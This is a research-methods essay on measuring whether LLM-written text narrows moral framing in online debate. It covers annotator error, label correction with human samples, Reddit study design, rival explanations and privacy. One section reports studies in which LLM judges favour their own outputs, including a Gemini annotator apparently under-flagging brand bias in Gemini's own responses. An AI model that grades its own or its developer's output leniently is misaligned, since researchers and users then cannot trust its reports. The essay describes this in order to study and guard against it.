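Suppose the four frames for assisted dying are equally common in human comments and in LLM comments, and an LLM annotator labels all the human comments correctly. In LLM comments, it labels every personal choice comment correctly but also mislabels 30 percent of the other comments as personal choice, perhaps because LLMs mention autonomy whatever their main point is.

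| Frame | True percentage, human and LLM | Measured in human comments | Measured in LLM comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal choice | 25 | 25 | 47.5 |
| Suffering | 25 | 25 | 17.5 |
| Protection | 25 | 25 | 17.5 |
| Sanctity of life | 25 | 25 | 17.5 |
| Effective number of frames | 4 | 4 | 3.6 |

Personal choice gains 30 percent of the other 75 points, or 22.5 points. The effective number of frames drops to about 3.6, even though the LLM comments are as varied as the human ones. This is differential error, meaning the error rate differs between the groups or periods being compared. If the annotator had made the same mistakes on human comments, both groups would have scored 3.6, and the researcher would have rightly concluded that the two were equally varied.

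On a forum, the false change would grow with the share of comments written by LLMs. The effective number would be 3.9 if LLMs wrote half and 3.6 if they wrote all. The forums with the most LLM text would appear to narrow the most, which is also what a researcher would expect if LLMs really were narrowing the debate.

Labeling errors can also hide convergence. Suppose 70 percent of LLM comments are about personal choice and three other frames have 10 percent each, which gives an effective number of 2.6. Many of the choice comments add a stock sentence on pain or safeguards, and the annotator labels 30 percent of all choice comments by that sentence, spread evenly over the other three frames. The measured shares are then 49, 17, 17 and 17 percent, and the effective number rises to 3.5. If human comments are spread evenly over the four frames, with an effective number of 4, the measured difference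 is only about a third of the real one.

A result is circular if LLMs influence both the texts and the measurement. This can happen if an LLM writes the list of frames, if it labels text that resembles its own output, if researchers check its labels against those of models with the same weaknesses, or if the people who supply reference labels get them from an LLM.

### When an LLM writes the list of frames

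Tamme, Hantel and Schepers (2026), in *Who Writes the Codebook?*, gave eight models the same samples of workplace interviews and had each model write a codebook for each of six themes. GPT-4.1's codebooks averaged 15 codes and DeepSeek v4-pro's averaged 25. In interviews about teams, Claude Opus 4.8 had separate codes for working hours, the causes of workload, protected time and stress. GPT-4.1 divided the same area into workload intensity, task allocation and task switching.

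All eight models then applied Opus's codebooks to all 668 interviews. The effective number of codes ranged from 15.4 to 22.6 across the themes and closely followed the number of codes in each codebook. A diversity figure can therefore depend on which model wrote the codebook. Each model wrote only one codebook per theme, so chance may explain some of the differences. There was also no human codebook to show which distinctions the models had missed.

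Comparisons of LLMs with human coders give mixed results. In *Designing an Auditable LLM-Supported Workflow for Qualitative Thematic Analysis* (2026), the LLM produced fewer but much larger themes than human analysts did. *LLMs for Survey Text Analysis* (2026) reported more encouraging results, using an index of how similarly two coders group the same answers, where 1 means identical groups and 0 means no more similarity than chance. Agreement between GPT-5 and the human coders was 0.61 for codes and 0.54 for themes, not far below the 0.68 reported for the human coders' own consistency.

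People who review an LLM's list of categories may not add the ones it left out. In *Large Language Models in Thematic Analysis* (2025), evaluators who didn't know the source of the codes chose the LLM's over a human's 58 times out of 95. The LLM's codes may have been better, but a reviewer who likes a tidy list is also unlikely to notice a missing category.

These studies examined what people said in interviews and surveys, so it is only an inference that an LLM's list of frames would suit LLM comments better than human ones. If it does, the resulting error could be serious. Suppose human comments use five frames equally often, LLM comments use only four of them, also equally often, and an LLM lists just those four. If coders file the fifth frame, such as a doctor's duty not to kill, under sanctity of life, the effective number of frames in human comments drops from 5 to 3.8. Human comments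 would then appear slightly less varied than LLM comments, which score 4.

People can keep a list of frames from fitting recent comments better than older ones by writing it after reading comments from every period, including the years before ChatGPT. Coders should also have an "other" category. If they use it more often for older comments than for recent ones, the list probably fits the recent comments better.

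### When an LLM labels text like its own

LLMs can favour their own text when they judge quality. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), GPT-4 preferred its own text in 59 percent of comparisons and the other text in 18 percent, with the rest ambiguous. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) suggests that familiarity may be the reason. LLM ratings varied with a text's perplexity, a measure of how unexpected the text is to the model, whether or not the model had written it. Perplexity affected people's ratings less.

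*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) may show a model labelling its own responses too leniently. Claude, Gemini and GPT models labelled 9,240 chatbot responses for manipulative behaviour, including brand bias, in which a chatbot promotes its developer's products. The Gemini annotator found less brand bias in Gemini's responses than the other two annotators did. Kran and colleagues call this a potential bias, since nobody knows which annotator was right. Even if the Gemini annotator did miss brand bias in Gemini's responses, it may not make similar errors when labelling frames in a moral debate.

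This evidence suggests that an annotator may recognise a frame more readily when a comment uses familiar phrases, but it doesn't directly show that LLMs label frames less accurately in LLM text. The effect could also improve accuracy. In *Text Annotation via Inductive Coding* (2025), evaluators rated LLM coders above human coders on easy sentences but below them on complex ones. If an LLM rewrites "You wouldn't let a dog go through this" as a plain statement about suffering, an annotator that missed the frame in the original may now find it. The suffering frame would then appear more common, although the writer's framing hadn't changed.

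Accuracy on human text is therefore not enough to validate an annotator. For example, Kim and colleagues had a Gemini model extract arguments from LLM essays, including Gemini's own, but they checked the extraction only on essays written by people.

### When several models make the same mistake

Using several LLMs as annotators helps only if they make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time in one large set of test results and 60 percent in another, at least about twice the baseline rate in each. More accurate models had more errors in common, so replacing weak annotators with stronger ones may make agreement between annotators less informative.

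Models from different companies can make the same errors. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1 and three Claude models all got the same six of 46 difficult science questions wrong. The test was small and exploratory, and science questions have definite answers, unlike many questions about frames. The result makes shared errors in frame labels plausible but doesn't establish how common they are.

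A majority vote can also preserve a bias when the annotators' individual mistakes are unrelated. Suppose 25 percent of comments use the personal choice frame, and three LLMs label these correctly but each mislabel 30 percent of the other comments as personal choice. If they mislabel the same comments, the vote puts personal choice at 47.5 percent. If their mistakes are independent, at least two of the three will still be wrong about 21.6 percent of the other comments, and the vote puts personal choice at 41.2 percent, still far above the true share.

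*Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) found that voting among three LLMs generally improved agreement with crowd workers who labelled harmful election posts, especially when the models came from different families. Agreement was slightly lower with five models. Comparing model families is useful for finding errors that only one family makes, but it can't show which model is right when they disagree, or reveal an error they all make. *JABER* (2026), a method for checking labels, therefore treats agreement among models as evidence of either a correct label or a shared bias.

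*What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) reports that taking a vote across ten wordings of the same instructions raised a measure of GPT-4o mini's consistency from 0.71 to 0.95. The paper warns that consistent labels may still be wrong.

### When human labels come from an LLM

Researchers check automated labels against reference labels made by trained people. The reference labels lose much of their value if those people have seen the LLM's answers. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) tested this with 410 annotators and more than 7,000 labels. Annotators who saw an LLM's suggestions didn't work faster, but they were more confident, and the distribution of their labels moved towards the LLM's. When researchers scored models against these assisted labels, F1 for some categories was as much as 0.56 higher than against unassisted labels.

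In that experiment the suggestions were part of the task. Secret LLM use by crowd workers would probably have a similar or stronger effect, because a worker who pastes in a comment and copies the answer contributes no judgement. It is hard to know how often this happens in a given project. Researchers can keep model suggestions away from coders and use trained coders whom they supervise. For *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, described below, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) disabled copying and pasting for crowd workers and added checks for bots. These measures make cheating harder, but a worker can still photograph the screen.

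### How often labelling errors change a study's conclusion

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested how often LLM labels lead to a different conclusion from human labels. They use "LLM hacking" to mean wrong conclusions that result from the choice of model, prompt or settings, whether or not the researcher intended them.

They collected 37 labelling tasks from 21 datasets, including several on frames. For each task they split the texts into two groups, such as Conservative and Labour manifestos, or tweets with and without the word "Trump". They then tested whether a label was significantly more common in one group, first with human labels and then with LLM labels. They tested 2,361 such hypotheses, using 18 models and at least five prompts per task. They counted a conclusion based on LLM labels as wrong if it showed a difference that the human labels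 didn't, missed one that they did, or reversed its direction.

Framing studies often compare how common a frame is in two groups or years, and labels from a language model can lead to the wrong conclusion about the difference. GPT-4o, the best model, found a false difference in 26 percent of cases where the human labels showed none. Where they did show one, it missed the difference 32 percent of the time and reversed it 4 percent of the time. Its overall risk, which weights the two kinds of case equally, was 31 percent, compared with about 50 percent for the smallest models and 53 percent for random labels. Certain models had a risk above 65 percent on some tasks, including one about frames.

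On one task, Baumann and colleagues found a 16 percent risk of a wrong conclusion even though the labels were highly accurate, with an F1 of 0.96. They also found no correlation between this risk and human agreement, which counts against the earlier suggestion in *Computational frame analysis revisited* that one model can safely label the rest when coders agree well. But this was a weak test, because human agreement was perfect for most of the tasks where they could measure it.

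A researcher who wanted a significant difference could have produced one in 94 percent of cases where the human labels showed none, just by choosing among the tested models and prompts. Registering the model and prompt in advance would prevent this, as would reporting the results for every combination tried.

The 31 percent figure isn't a reliable estimate of current models' failure rate, since the study's models are now old. The risk was highest near the threshold for statistical significance, where a second team of human coders might have reversed some conclusions too. Baumann and colleagues also removed texts on which human annotators disagreed, which leaves out cases where a different label might be defensible.

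Nakamura and colleagues report more favourable results for recent models. They had 13 LLMs and three human coders label 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. In the seven studies with higher human agreement, the average Krippendorff's alpha was 0.61 among the human coders and, excluding one old model, 0.47 to 0.64 between the LLMs and the coders. In the other seven, it was 0.28 among the coders and 0.29 to 0.44 between the same LLMs and the coders. The LLMs disagreed with the coders mostly on texts on which the coders disagreed with each other. When the researchers rewrote one vague codebook, alpha among the coders rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and most recent models also improved.

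Many apparent LLM errors may come from unclear texts or rules. For cases that remain ambiguous, Nakamura and colleagues recommend reporting a range of possible results. Average agreement doesn't show whether the remaining disagreements favour one label, and a slight preference for the "personal choice" label in one kind of text could distort a framing study. The researchers did the human coding themselves, without the training or discussion that a coding team would normally have. The texts, which included United Nations climate debates and medieval advice to rulers, can't show how LLMs handle comments written by other LLMs.

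### Errors that favour acceptable labels

Surveys suffer from social-desirability bias when people give respectable answers instead of accurate ones. In *Two Wrongs, No Right*, Kotte (2026) looked for a similar bias in three small open models (Zephyr, Mistral and Qwen2.5) on six tweet-labelling tasks, one of which was to label stance on abortion.

Humans labeled 67.5 percent of the 280 abortion tweets as against abortion. With a neutral prompt, Zephyr labeled only 27.9 percent that way, and Mistral and Qwen each labeled 43.9 percent. All three used the neutral label too often. Even the best combination of model and prompt reached only 53.9 percent. Telling Mistral to be safe and fair lowered its figure further, to 37.1 percent. Adding another model to the panel wouldn't have exposed the undercount, since all three erred in the same direction.

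The models erred in different directions on harmful language. Zephyr missed 73 percent of offensive tweets. In a separate task, Mistral labelled 60 percent of harmless tweets as hate speech. Zephyr correctly estimated the share of hateful tweets at 43 percent, but only because its errors cancelled out. It missed 32 percent of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 24 percent of the others. As with the frame detector described earlier, these errors would no longer cancel out if the true share changed.

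Kotte did not test frames or recent large models, and the stance result comes from one topic. Still, a bias towards neutral could distort measurements of framing diversity within stances. Suppose half of the opponents of assisted dying use the sanctity frame in blunt language and half use the protection frame in mild language. If an annotator labels all the mild comments neutral, the opponents will appear to use one frame instead of two. If LLM editing makes more comments sound mild, this error will become more common as LLM use grows.

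### Correcting frame shares with human labels

Researchers can correct the shares if people label a random sample of the comments that the LLM labelled. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, adds the average difference between the human and LLM labels in the sample to the LLM's original share:

corrected share of frame f = (1/N) Σ mᵢ(f) + (1/n) Σ [hᵢ(f) − mᵢ(f)]

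Here mᵢ(f) is 1 if the LLM gave comment i frame f and 0 otherwise, and hᵢ(f) is defined the same way for the human label. The first sum covers all N comments, and the second covers only the n comments with human labels.

Suppose a corpus contains 10,000 LLM comments like those in the first example, and people label 400 of them. A typical sample would give these results:

| Frame | LLM labels, all comments | Human labels, sample | LLM labels, sample | Correction, in points | Corrected percentage |
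|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal choice | 4,750 | 100 | 190 | −22.5 | 25 |
| Suffering | 1,750 | 100 | 70 | +7.5 | 25 |
| Protection | 1,750 | 100 | 70 | +7.5 | 25 |
| Sanctity of life | 1,750 | 100 | 70 | +7.5 | 25 |

The effective number of frames returns to 4. Unlike the formula that uses a detector's recall and false-positive rate, this one doesn't require estimating those rates separately.

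Design-based supervised learning, which Egami and colleagues developed, gives each comment a corrected value. In its simplest form:

corrected value = mᵢ(f) + (Sᵢ / πᵢ) [hᵢ(f) − mᵢ(f)]

Sᵢ is 1 if a person labelled the comment and 0 if not, and πᵢ is the probability that the researcher would select it for labelling. Averaging the values gives the corrected share. In the example, πᵢ is 400/10,000, or 0.04, so each human label represents 25 comments. People found 90 comments in the sample that the LLM had wrongly labelled as personal choice. The total for that frame therefore falls by 90 × 25 = 2,250, from 4,750 to 2,500.

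The two methods give the same result here, but the second also allows unequal sampling. A researcher could have people check more of the comments on which LLMs disagree. Every comment still needs a known, nonzero chance of being selected, including those on which all the models agree, because otherwise nobody would discover errors the models share. Baumann and colleagues explain that if this condition holds, the correction works however biased the LLM is.

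It may not add much precision, though. In the example, the standard error for personal choice is about 2.0 points, compared with 2.1 using only the 400 human labels. For each of the other frames, it falls from 2.1 to 1.3 points. Another method, confidence-driven inference, can give the LLM less weight when its labels are unreliable. Giving the LLM about half weight would lower the standard error for personal choice to 1.7 points.

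Baumann and colleagues tested these methods among 21 ways to reduce the risk of wrong conclusions. Using LLM labels without correction, or replacing them with human labels only where those existed, produced false differences in 30 to 38 percent of cases. Design-based supervised learning greatly reduced that rate, and confidence-driven inference cut it to the intended 5 percent. But these two methods also raised the share of real differences that were missed or reversed, by as much as 60 percentage points. Using 1,000 human labels and no LLM labels had the lowest overall risk of a wrong conclusion, about 20 percent. The comparison is somewhat biased towards human labels, because the "correct" conclusion came from the full set of human labels, and in some tasks a sample could make up as much as 70 percent of that set.

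### Sampling every group that the study compares

People need to label a random sample from each combination of origin, period and stance. Suppose a corpus has equal numbers of human and LLM comments, and the researcher estimates a single correction from a combined sample. That correction will subtract 11.25 points from the share of the personal choice frame in each group. The combined share will be correct, at 25 percent, but the share will be 13.75 percent for human comments and 36.25 percent for LLM comments, which leaves the false gap at 22.5 points. A correction based only on comments from before ChatGPT would be no better, because the labeling LLM made no mistakes on those.

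The LLM may mislabel stance as well as frame. The researcher can use its stance labels to choose which comments to sample, but people should then label both stance and frame in the sample. The researcher can use these labels to correct the share of each pair, such as "against, protection", and build the table of frames by stance from the corrected shares. If people corrected only the frames, a mild opponent whom the LLM had labelled neutral would stay in the wrong group.

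The researcher should correct the shares before calculating entropy. The methods above correct averages, and a frame's share is an average of zeros and ones, but entropy depends on the logarithms of all the shares. The corrected shares still add up to 100 percent, because each change of label moves a comment from one frame to another. A rare frame's corrected share can be slightly negative by chance, in which case the researcher can merge the frame with a related one or collect more labels. To calculate an interval for the effective number, the researcher should resample both the human labels and the comments.

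Two origins, two periods and two stances already make eight groups, so labelling 400 comments in each is expensive. A pilot can show which groups have the largest differences between people's labels and the LLM's, and those groups need the largest samples.

A correction can't be better than the human labels it uses. If 40 percent of the supposedly human labels in the example were copies of the LLM's, the correction would remove only 60 percent of the error, leaving personal choice at 34 percent. People may also label polished LLM comments differently from rough human ones, even without help from a model. Having two coders label each comment independently would reveal some of these problems, but not mistakes both coders make.

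### When nobody knows who wrote a comment

On most forums, the researcher can't tell which comments LLMs wrote. A random sample from each period and stance group still contains human and LLM comments in roughly their true proportions, so the correction works for the group as a whole. The researcher can therefore measure whether framing on the forum has become less diverse, but not how diverse the human and LLM comments are separately.

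Marker words may help separate the LLM's framing from people's, but they don't remove labelling errors. In the earlier forum example, an LLM wrote 100 of the 130 comments with "crucial" and 400 of the 1,870 without it. Suppose people and the LLM both use the personal-choice frame in 25 percent of comments. The biased annotator would find it in 42 percent of the comments with "crucial" and 30 percent of the others. Solving the two equations would then put the frame's rate at 25 percent for people and 47.5 percent for the LLM, so the researcher would mistake the annotator's error for a difference in framing.

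If people label random samples of both sets of comments, the corrected share is 25 percent in each set, and the equations correctly give 25 percent for both people and the LLM. This result still depends on the earlier assumptions about marker words.

An unreliable AI-text detector can be useful for choosing which comments people should label, since the correction accounts for each comment's chance of being selected. But some comments it classes as human will be by LLMs, so even perfectly corrected frame shares for that group wouldn't describe human framing.

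### Checks with old and rewritten comments

Comments from before ChatGPT are useful because people almost certainly wrote them. Running the full analysis on several earlier years shows how much the annotator's results vary when LLM use can't be the cause. Comparing its labels with human labels also shows which frames it misses in ordinary comments. These checks can't detect errors that occur only in LLM text, so the annotator in the worked example would pass them perfectly. They may also overstate an annotator's accuracy on new comments, because the old comments, or discussions of them, may have been in the model's training data.

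To test the effect of LLM style, a researcher can have an LLM reword old comments while keeping their frames. If the annotator's labels then change, either the style caused an error or the rewording changed the frame. The second can happen, since LLMs sometimes changed what the student essays said even when told to correct only the grammar. People should therefore label both versions without knowing which is the original, and the researcher should keep only the pairs they give the same frame. It also helps to use several models for the rewording, including one from the annotator's family.

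Suppose people confirm that 400 rewritten comments keep their original frames, with 100 comments each about suffering, protection, sanctity and personal choice. If the annotator labelled every original correctly but now labels 90 of the 300 comments in the first three groups as personal choice, it is making the same error as in the worked example. If its labels don't change, style alone probably doesn't cause errors on comments like these.

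Free-form LLM comments could still mislead the annotator. An LLM writing a comment from a short request may add a paragraph on autonomy that a careful rewording would not contain. Keeping only pairs with the same frame also tends to remove borderline comments, which an annotator is most likely to mislabel. If the list of frames lacks a category, the original and the rewritten comment can receive the same wrong label.

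## Designing a study of moral discussion online

To measure whether LLMs have narrowed a moral debate, a researcher needs a place where people argued about the same questions before ChatGPT and still do. Two subreddits, which are separately moderated forums on Reddit, come close. On r/AmItheAsshole, people describe a conflict from their own lives and ask whether they were in the wrong. On r/changemyview, they state an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it.

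### Collections of moral discussion

Commenters on r/AmItheAsshole give one of five verdicts: the poster is in the wrong (YTA), the poster isn't (NTA), everyone is (ESH), nobody is (NAH), or the story needs more information (INFO). After 18 hours, a bot labels the post with the verdict from the highest-scoring comment. *Mapping Topics in 100,000 Real-life Moral Dilemmas* (Nguyen, Lyall and colleagues, 2022) uses posts up to April 2020, excluding those with very little text or fewer than ten comments. Scruples, a smaller collection, has 32,000 dilemmas and 625,000 judgements, according to *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026).

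For the period after ChatGPT's release, *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) collected comments that give a verdict and a reason, and *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) collected longer posts. The table also includes the two moral-foundation corpora on which Fu and Rizoiu trained their detector.

| Collection | Size | Period | Information about stance |
|---|---|---|---|
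| r/AmItheAsshole, Nguyen and colleagues | 108,307 posts, 9.0 million comments | June 2013–April 2020 | Verdicts on the poster |
| r/AmItheAsshole, *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* | 22,451 posts, 684,360 comments | July–December 2024 | Verdicts, NTA and YTA only |
| r/AmItheAsshole, *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* | 2,939 posts | January–March 2025 | Verdicts on the poster |
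| Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus | 17,886 comments | Before ChatGPT | None |
| Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus | 34,987 tweets | Before ChatGPT | None |

The moral-foundation corpora are useful for testing a detector on human text, but they can't show a change over time. Fu and Rizoiu also used 320 debate arguments, covering 16 topics, that do have for-and-against labels. These are too few to train a detector but enough for a first check on whether it confuses moral language with stance.

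None of the three r/AmItheAsshole collections in the table covers the two and a half years before ChatGPT. A researcher can fill this gap with Arctic Shift, a public Reddit archive that succeeded Pushshift. Pushshift originally missed some posts, which its maintainers later recovered, and any archive probably lacks some of what users or moderators deleted quickly.

The same verdict can imply opposite stances on a moral proposition, depending on the question asked. Suppose a woman asks whether she was wrong to refuse to nurse a father she hasn't spoken to for ten years. "NTA" means that she had no duty to nurse him. If her brother asks whether he was wrong to criticise her refusal, "NTA" suggests that she did. Coders therefore have to translate each verdict into a stance on the proposition. They should work from the comments, because the post's label reflects only one of them.

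The forum has other biases. Readers hear only the poster's side, and the forum usually judges that the poster is not in the wrong. The verdict was NTA on 65 percent of posts in 2018 and 55 percent in 2019. The forum is for non-violent conflicts, so stories about violent parents may be missing.

On r/changemyview, the poster's opinion serves as the proposition, and posters award a "delta" to comments that change their minds. Direct replies are supposed to challenge the poster, so they will mostly take the opposing side whatever the commenters believe. The forum is therefore better for comparing how comments with the same stance frame a question than for measuring how widely stances vary.

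### How people pose everyday dilemmas

Nguyen and colleagues used a topic model to sort the r/AmItheAsshole posts into 47 topics, then checked the topics with survey participants. Most dilemmas combined at least two topics, such as family and money. Communication and manners were common topics, which suggests that people often treat the way someone did something as part of what was wrong with it. No topic covered medical dilemmas, so anyone who wants posts about caring for a sick parent will have to search for them and read the results.

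Nguyen and colleagues also counted moral words. Nearly every post about family contained a word from the care foundation. Posts about family and religion often appealed to both sanctity and loyalty, while the top comments concentrated on sanctity. This difference may reflect length rather than a narrower view of the moral question, because one listed word was enough to count and posts averaged around 400 words. A shorter comment has fewer chances to contain each kind of word. Nguyen and colleagues also found that comments critical of the poster used more of every foundation, and they similarly note that those comments tend to be longer.

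### How much of Reddit LLMs write

Published estimates of AI-generated text on Reddit are mostly low, but they measure different things. *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?* (2024) reports that a detector flagged about 1.3 percent of Reddit texts in the months before ChatGPT was released, which is less than the detector's false-positive rate. An estimate of 1 or 2 percent from such a detector could therefore consist entirely of false positives.

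In *Machines in the Crowd?*, La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025) examined 9 million comments posted in 51 subreddits between 2022 and 2024. The highest share of machine-generated comments in any forum and month was 8.5 percent, on r/teenagers. Among five discussion forums, including r/changemyview, the highest was 1.3 percent. These figures are deliberately conservative, since they counted a comment only if the detector gave it at least a 0.99 probability of being machine-generated. Lowering that threshold to 0.95 doubled the estimated prevalence. They also excluded comments shorter than 250 tokens, about three-quarters of the total.

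In *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) estimated that the machine-written share of posts rose 2 to 3 percentage points more in forums for practical advice than in hobby forums between 2021–22 and 2024–25. This difference doesn't give the total for either kind of forum. Their detectors could hardly detect comments by some of the newer models.

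In *Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now* (2026), Sarah Gilbert, a researcher and Reddit moderator, estimates that around 5 percent of Reddit's content is AI-generated, compared with perhaps 40 percent of LinkedIn's, and partly credits moderators for Reddit's lower share. The only figure specific to r/AmItheAsshole comes from a post on a personal blog, Datomancer's *how much of reddit is just ai slop* (2025), which says that 23 percent of the forum's posts are "potentially" by AI. That figure needs independent confirmation, and it covers only posts, whose authors may use LLMs more than commenters do.

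These numbers determine how large a study has to be. Suppose 30 percent of human comments use a certain frame, and LLMs have modified 5 percent of comments. Even if every modified comment used the frame, its share would rise only to 33.5 percent. Assuming perfect labels and independent comments, a study would need about 2,700 comments from each period to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that rise. A study with a few hundred comments could detect only a much larger change.

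### The study, step by step

1. Write down a few moral propositions that people discuss often enough in every period. Draw up the list of frames after reading comments from all the periods.
2. Choose two windows that cover the same months of the year, because topics are seasonal. Family and celebrations rose on r/AmItheAsshole in the last three days of 2019, for example, while school fell. December 2021–May 2022 and December 2024–May 2025 would work.
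3. Draw threads at random, then the same number of direct replies from each, so that one famous thread can't dominate.
4. Have coders who don't know the date label the stance and frames of a random sample from each period and stance. An LLM can label the rest if the researcher uses the human labels to correct its frame shares.
5. Match the two periods on topic and length.
6. Estimate the LLM-modified share from wording, with reference comments made for this forum and these years.
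7. Calculate the effective number of stances and the effective number of frames within stances, with the same stance weights in both periods. Resample whole threads to get the intervals.
8. Repeat the analysis on earlier dates and in comparison forums.

Researchers must match posts on more than the proposition under discussion. If more of the later posts describe neglectful parents, commenters will discuss neglect more, even if nobody has changed how they would frame a given story. Coders should record the reason for the estrangement and the kind of help needed, so that researchers can compare similar stories. They should also record the post's frame, because an LLM that rewrites a post may introduce a frame that human commenters then repeat.

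Longer comments have room for more frames, and machine-generated comments tend to be long. In La Cava and colleagues' discussion forums, they averaged 419 words, compared with 253 for human comments. Matching comments on length controls for this difference but can also hide part of an LLM's effect, so the researcher should report the results with and without matching.

The last step is to check whether an apparent effect is just an older trend. Ibrahim and Zaki found that posts in forums for idle curiosity, such as r/explainlikeimfive, fell 18.3 percent relative to hobby forums after ChatGPT's release (p = 0.002). They then ran the same calculation at 66 earlier dates, when ChatGPT can't have had any effect, and found that the average fall was about as large, because the forums had been shrinking at that rate for years.

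A framing study will have fewer placebo dates. The proposed windows are three years apart, so the windows in each placebo pair should be too. r/AmItheAsshole grew rapidly in 2018, and if the first usable window starts in December of that year, only seven starting months leave room for a second window before ChatGPT's release. Those seven pairs overlap so much that they amount to little more than one or two independent tests. Windows a year apart would allow many more placebo dates, but the later window in the actual comparison would then fall in the first months after ChatGPT's release, when fewer people used it.

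Good comparison forums would discuss the same propositions but have a smaller rise in LLM use. Advice forums that strictly moderate AI text are one example. Hobby forums suit a study of post counts, but they are less suitable here because people on a forum like r/knitting seldom argue about moral questions such as duties to parents. Some members of the comparison forums will also use LLMs, so the comparison will tend to understate any effect.

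### Deciding in advance what counts as convergence

The researcher should register the following interpretations before looking at the later comments.

| | Fewer effective stances | No fewer effective stances |
|---|---|---|
| **Fewer effective frames within stances** | Both kinds of convergence | Framing convergence |
| **No fewer effective frames within stances** | Stance convergence | Neither |

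A fall should count only if it is larger than any fall at the placebo dates and larger than the fall in the comparison forums, with a 95 percent interval for the latter difference that excludes zero. It should also reach a minimum size, such as 0.3 effective frames. If the interval is so wide that a fall of 0.3 remains possible, the result is inconclusive rather than "neither".

### An invented example

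Four frames could each support either side of the proposition "An adult should help care for a seriously ill parent, even if the two are estranged."

| Frame | Should help | Needn't help |
|---|---|---|
| The parent's conduct | She fed and housed you for eighteen years. | He left when you were six. |
| The carer's wellbeing | You'll never forgive yourself if you stay away. | Going back would undo years of recovery. |
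| Family ties | She is still your mother. | Sharing DNA doesn't make someone family. |
| Fairness to relatives | Your sister can't do all of it alone. | Your sister chose to stay in touch, so let her choose this too. |

The numbers in the next table are invented. They represent 400 comments from each period, already matched and corrected, with one main frame each.

| Period and stance | Parent's conduct | Carer's wellbeing | Family ties | Fairness to relatives | Total |
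|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–22, should help | 20 | 20 | 40 | 20 | 100 |
| 2021–22, needn't help | 150 | 90 | 30 | 30 | 300 |
| 2024–25, should help | 10 | 60 | 20 | 10 | 100 |
| 2024–25, needn't help | 45 | 225 | 15 | 15 | 300 |

The split between the sides is 100 to 300 in both periods, which is 1.8 effective stances. The effective number of frames within stances falls from 3.4 to 2.4. If the comments were independent, the 95 percent interval for that fall would be about 0.7 to 1.2, and resampling whole threads would probably widen it.

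Suppose the figure in the comparison forums fell by 0.2 and no placebo date produced a relative fall of more than 0.3. The remaining fall of about 0.8 would count as framing convergence under the registered rule if its interval excluded zero. In this example, people still disagree about whether the adult child should help, but both sides now mostly discuss what helping would do to the carer.

The data would have shown stance convergence alone if 40 people in 2024–25 had said "should help" and 360 "needn't", with each side keeping its earlier mix of frames. The effective number of stances would then have fallen from 1.8 to 1.4.

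The table doesn't show that LLMs caused the change in framing. Suppose the wording suggests that LLMs modified 10 percent of the later comments on the "needn't help" side. If all of those used the wellbeing frame and the other comments kept the old mix of frames, the wellbeing frame's share on that side would be 37 percent (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.30), but the observed share is 75 percent. Most of the change would then have come from comments that people wrote themselves, and those people may have picked up the frame from LLMs or from somewhere else.

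### Rival explanations

News is one possible cause of a change in framing. For example, a celebrity's memoir about a cruel parent could make thousands of people think about the carer's wellbeing. Liu's reanalysis of political comments on Reddit found that their similarity varied with how often people mentioned Trump and how active right-wing users were. Comparison forums help only if their members follow the same news, so it also helps to check whether the result holds without the weeks around a major story.

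A forum's membership also changes over time. r/AmItheAsshole had over 3 million members when Nguyen and colleagues wrote about it, and more than 22 million by the time of *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*. New members may bring frames from elsewhere. Comparing only people who commented in both periods would remove this effect.

Reddit itself decides much of what people see and which posts stay up. In June 2023, many communities restricted posting to protest Reddit's new charges for data access. Reddit licensed its content to Google in February 2024, and that May Google began showing AI-written answers above its search results. Posting in practical-advice forums was 24 percent higher in 2024–25 than in 2021–22, relative to hobby forums, but Ibrahim and Zaki decline to attribute the increase to ChatGPT because of these other changes.

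Ranking can make a frame more visible without making it more common. Machine-generated and human comments received significantly different scores in 26 of La Cava and colleagues' 102 comparisons, and the machine-generated comments scored higher in 25 of those 26. If readers see high-scoring comments first, a few machine-generated comments could influence many people. Weighting a random sample of comments by score would give a rough idea of what people read, in addition to what they write.

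Moderators and automated filters remove some comments before a researcher can collect them. If they get better at catching AI text, the estimated LLM share will fall even if people use LLMs just as much. Engadget's *Reddit to combat AI with more AI* reports that Reddit now uses LLMs to find suspicious activity and catches about 25,000 posts and comments a day. Data collection windows that extend into 2026 would include this change.

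Bots are a separate problem from people who use LLMs to help them write. La Cava and colleagues traced all the machine-generated comments they found to about 2 percent of active users, and some of those accounts may have been bots. In March 2026 Reddit announced that it would label declared bots and ask suspicious accounts to prove they are human, according to The News International's *Human or bot?*. Reddit still permits AI-generated content that follows its rules, so an account that passes the test may post LLM text. A researcher can repeat the analysis without the most prolific accounts.

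Finally, people imitate one another. *A history of the advice genre on Reddit* describes dozens of podcasts, blogs and video channels that retell Reddit stories, so newcomers may arrive knowing what a typical verdict sounds like. Commenters can also copy the top reply within a thread. The researcher could separate these two kinds of imitation by comparing comments from a thread's first few minutes with later ones. If the early comments have narrowed as much as the later ones, copying within the thread can't be the main reason.

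### Privacy

A study of estranged parents will collect stories about neglect and abuse, often with enough detail for a relative to recognise the family. Ibrahim and Zaki never requested usernames and discarded each text after scoring it. They also chose not to trace individual accounts, because their sample included forums for grief and abuse survivors.

A framing study can't follow that example completely, because coders have to read the comments. Researchers can still store the comments without usernames, run the annotating LLM on their own computers, and publish paraphrases, since anyone can find an exact quotation with a search engine. Before publication, they can check for and remove comments that users have since deleted. Comparing the same people over time requires linking their comments. Researchers can do this with random codes, storing the key separately and destroying it afterwards,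 but long posting histories may identify people even without names. For a subject like this one, it may be better to give up that comparison.

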